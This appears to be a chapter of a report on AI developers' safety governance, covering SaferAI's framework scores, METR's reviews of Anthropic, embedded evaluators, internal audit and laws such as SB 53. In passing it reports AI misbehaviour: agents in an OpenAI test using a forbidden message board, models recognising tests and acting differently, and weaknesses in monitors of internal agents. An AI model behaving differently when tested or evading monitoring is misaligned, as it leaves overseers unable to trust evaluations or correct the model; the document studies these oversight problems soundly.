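In June 2026 the staff on call at OpenAI decided on their own that a test could continue after its agents had used a forbidden message board. A company can make some of these decisions in advance by writing rules. AI developers publish theirs in safety frameworks, which cover the risks a company tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, twelve companies had published one and six signatories had not.

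### Who decides

OpenAI's framework has the most developed process for raising risks with leaders. Staff record test results in a Capabilities Report and planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises the company's leaders. The leaders make the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without the group. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions.

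The table covers six developers and uses the versions of their frameworks that SaferAI scored, all from 2025.

| Developer | Owner of the risk | Who approves a release | Who hears of a threshold | How staff report a breach | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No clear owner | Company leaders, with advice | Safety Advisory Group | Whistleblower policy, no promise against retaliation | Reports on request |
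| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, in part | Chief executive and that officer | Both of them, and in some cases the US government | Anonymously to that officer, or to directors if it concerns the officer | Capability and safeguards reports |
| Google DeepMind | None named | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Governments, as an aim, if public safety is at risk | Not stated | Not stated |
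| Meta | No clear owner | A leadership team | No firm rule | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Designated senior executives | The public, through a published risk rating | Existing channels, with anonymity and protection | Barely mentioned |
| xAI | Few details | Unclear | Possibly law enforcement | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government | Not stated |

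A company with a missing entry may still have such an arrangement, but employees can't learn what it is from the published rules. Some of the gaps are new. Google DeepMind's previous framework named three internal councils, and the next version replaced them with an unnamed governance function. xAI first promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but six months later wrote that it "may notify" them.

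Anthropic has changed its rules the most since then. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the scored version in February 2026 and dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. It also introduced regular Risk Reports on how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, sign off when models make big advances. He sees the rest as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time.

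Anthropic has changed its scaling policy often. It lists version 3.3 as taking effect on 26 May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect six weeks later, the fourth revision in under five months. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each version, so outsiders can at least see the changes. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology moves this fast, but repeated changes to the procedures of Boeing's safety system confused its staff.

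### Marks out of a hundred

Stelling and colleagues marked each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A mark of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher marked the governance criteria and another marked the rest, and two more checked all the marks for consistency.

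The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the companies on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Governance is also where the companies can learn the most from other industries, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and audit committees for decades.

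Four of the criteria bear most directly on how warnings travel.

| Developer | Escalation procedures | Executive risk officer | Advisory committee | Speak-up culture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 10% | 90% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% | 90% | 25% | 33% |
| G42 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 90% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
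| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 75% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

A company could go from zero to full marks on all four of these criteria and gain only about four points overall. Escalation procedures count for about 1.6% of the total, because they carry a quarter of the weight for decision-making, which carries a quarter of the weight for governance, which carries a quarter of the total. The other three criteria count for about 0.8% each. The scores on the individual criteria are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking to whether bad news reaches the top at these companies.

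The column heading "Escalation procedures" refers to plans for incidents, such as pausing training or restricting access to a model after a security breach. NVIDIA leads in this column because it promises regular safety drills. "Speak-up culture" mostly means a safe way to report that the company has broken its own policy. Neither covers an engineer with three hot runs and a guess about the oil, or the testers who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off, because they had no incident or breach to report. NVIDIA also interviews its engineering teams to find early warning signs. This practice comes closest to helping such people, because an engineer with a vague worry doesn't have to decide whether it deserves a report.

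### What the documents leave out

The marks cover companies' published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the safety report that its framework had led people to expect. They also marked whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company could earn a high mark for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

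In May 2025 Anthropic, the top scorer, first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Nobody could have learned this by assessing Anthropic's written policy. It became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its Risk Report of August 2026, which counts in favour of requiring such reports.

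Other scorers rank the companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counted safety research and other publications. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, to write its framework, and G42 then came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 marks, so readers can check G42's. Smaller companies may also find it easy to promise things that nobody is pressing them to do.

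None of the marks covers version 3.0 or later of Anthropic's rules. Version 3.0 could raise or lower Anthropic's marks, because it weakened the promise to pause but added Risk Reports and rules for outside review of them.

### An auditor who answers to the board

A board that hears about risk only from managers has the problem that Boeing's directors had before 2019. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that these developers adopt internal audit, as banks already do. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's risk management works. They report to the board, usually to its audit committee, and not to senior management.

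Schuett places internal auditors third in a scheme much like the three levels of British assurance, after the staff who build the product and the safety team that challenges them. In the helicopter programme, an internal auditor might pick twenty entries from the issue register and trace who heard about each one, when, and in what words, rather than measure the bearing. At an AI company, she could do the same with twenty alerts from the monitoring system.

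Under the proposal, auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. The contact role would suit an employee who wants to reach the board without going through an executive or contacting a newspaper.

Schuett also lists three limits of internal audit. It adds friction, senior management can capture it, and it depends on the auditors being able to recognise a bad practice.

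Capture seems the most serious problem, because auditors who report to directors still rely on executives for access, information and often their next job. NASA's Technical Authorities were independent, but that didn't help much with Starliner, when the whole agency wanted the same thing. Auditors may also be less able to do the job at an AI company than at a bank, because they have few settled standards to audit against. Friction with auditors can make staff report more defensively, as it did on the audited American IT projects.

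Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger financial results. As with busy hotlines, the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Preventing fraud is also easier than noticing that nobody has connected three sightings of a message board.

Few AI developers give auditors this role in their published rules. Microsoft scored highest on the criterion, at 50%, because it places its framework under its independent internal audit, though it's unclear whether the auditors look at AI risks or only at whether staff followed the procedure. G42 and Anthropic scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%. The other seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero. Most listed companies have adopted some version of the three lines model, so Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA probably have internal auditors.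 The zeros mean that their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI risk.

Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having a chief risk officer, and only Anthropic described such a job in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train or release models and also took anonymous reports about breaches of the policy. An employee who thought a release broke the rules would therefore, by default, be reporting it to someone who had approved it. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make the decisions or to challenge them.

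### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has had outsiders check its reasoning as well as its models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy. Its review covered the 11 February version. METR received a revised version on 3 March and expected the public report to change in the same direction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report did not establish it.

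In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that estimate in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

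That second doubt matters more than the agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that a safe model passes the company's tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of misalignment from 10% to 1.2%. If a misaligned model would pass 70% of the time, a pass cuts it only to 7.6%. In both cases, the company would tell its board that the model had passed.

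Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's August report acknowledged that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, and may do so more often than researchers believe. This can make test results a less reliable guide to how a model will behave in use, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a mechanical part such as a gearbox.

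METR agreed mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason gets weaker with each more capable release. A director who remembers only that an independent reviewer confirmed the risk as "low" would miss this. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did, so outsiders who relied on the public report would have been too reassured.

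### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers who read a company's report depend on what the company chose to write. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the developers, with much the same access to systems, documents and staff as employees who do similar work. Regulators already have people on site in nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses.

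METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. The second attempt was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. During that investigation, the evaluators could not query the model involved.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently and to cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The first includes whether staff pass on and review the monitors' alerts, the part that failed at OpenAI.

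They also propose a route for what the evaluators find:

1. A senior employee responsible for safety receives the findings and is formally accountable for the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. Particularly serious concerns go to a government body if the company's own arrangements have failed to deal with them.

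Charnock and colleagues would add the third step as the practice matures. Alongside this route, the evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would publish its plan for acting on their recommendations. The company could remove sensitive information from the report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

This would be an independent channel, since the evaluators' careers don't depend on the managers they are reporting on. It would also give them an agreed way to take an ignored warning to people above the programme, which the Ajax scientists lacked. The process could still fail at the first step, because somebody must decide that a concern is serious or that the senior employee has left it unresolved, and Marshall's managers thought they had resolved the O-ring problem.

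The idea has won support quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised outsiders employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. By mid-October METR had a team of six with employee-level access at Anthropic.

### What the law requires

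In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should govern advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation, under the motto "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

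SB 53 requires the largest developers to give certain employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must tell the person each month what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

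These rules address several of the failures in other programmes. A manager can't hold back a report because it is inconvenient, as happened to the safety team's brief on Ajax, and the monthly update makes staff less likely to conclude that nobody read their report. Staff also need only report in good faith, a much lower standard than the "clear and sound rationale" required for a NASA dissent.

But the duty covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee in the position of the mechanic who keeps changing seals is not covered. The quarterly schedule is also slow for companies that release a model every month.

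SB 53 also requires developers to publish a safety framework, and they face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law's future is also uncertain. Critics quoted by thezvi say that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, would override significant parts of state law.

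The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for the most serious risks at every level from operational teams to the board, and to arrange internal or outside assurance for the directors. They should also remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against people who take information to the authorities. The code suggests anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy culture, but it leaves more details of internal reporting to each company than SB 53 does. The Act's rules on these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them was scheduled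 to begin a year later.

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply. Developers' own frameworks are less strict. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

### Cost, secrecy and rules on paper

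Outside scrutiny takes up the time of the people who know most about the risks. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessments may slow or displace other work, and suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison officer to reduce the burden. That time is well spent if the evaluators find something, but six evaluators may not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell would still rather have them than not. Other security specialists quoted there were more enthusiastic, and one called the arrangement the best news of the week.

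Secrecy is harder to solve with money. Evaluators on site will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and a developer may fear lawsuits over what they find. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The developer's control over publication remains a problem. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the published report left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Redaction keeps information from the public, and the company's directors could still ask for the full text, but a redacted report can't show whether they do.

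The third objection is that companies will satisfy the rules only on paper. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues did not score because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the framework as a weaker alternative that contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticisms by citing Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos as steps that had put the company at some disadvantage. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has an incentive to promise little in it.

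David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in October 2026 and argued in an essay that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules or new laws to its culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes the essay and agrees, adding that people determined to get round a rule will always find a way. Robinson's inside knowledge of how such reports are produced makes his criticism hard to dismiss, although he had just left in protest.

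Culture and rules are connected, because the wording of a rule affects who can speak up. Anthropic's anonymous channel, for example, was for reporting breaches of the company's policy. An employee who sees a release without an outside test can report a breach if the policy requires one before every release. If the policy requires a test "as appropriate", the employee can only disagree with the executive who decided that a test wasn't appropriate.
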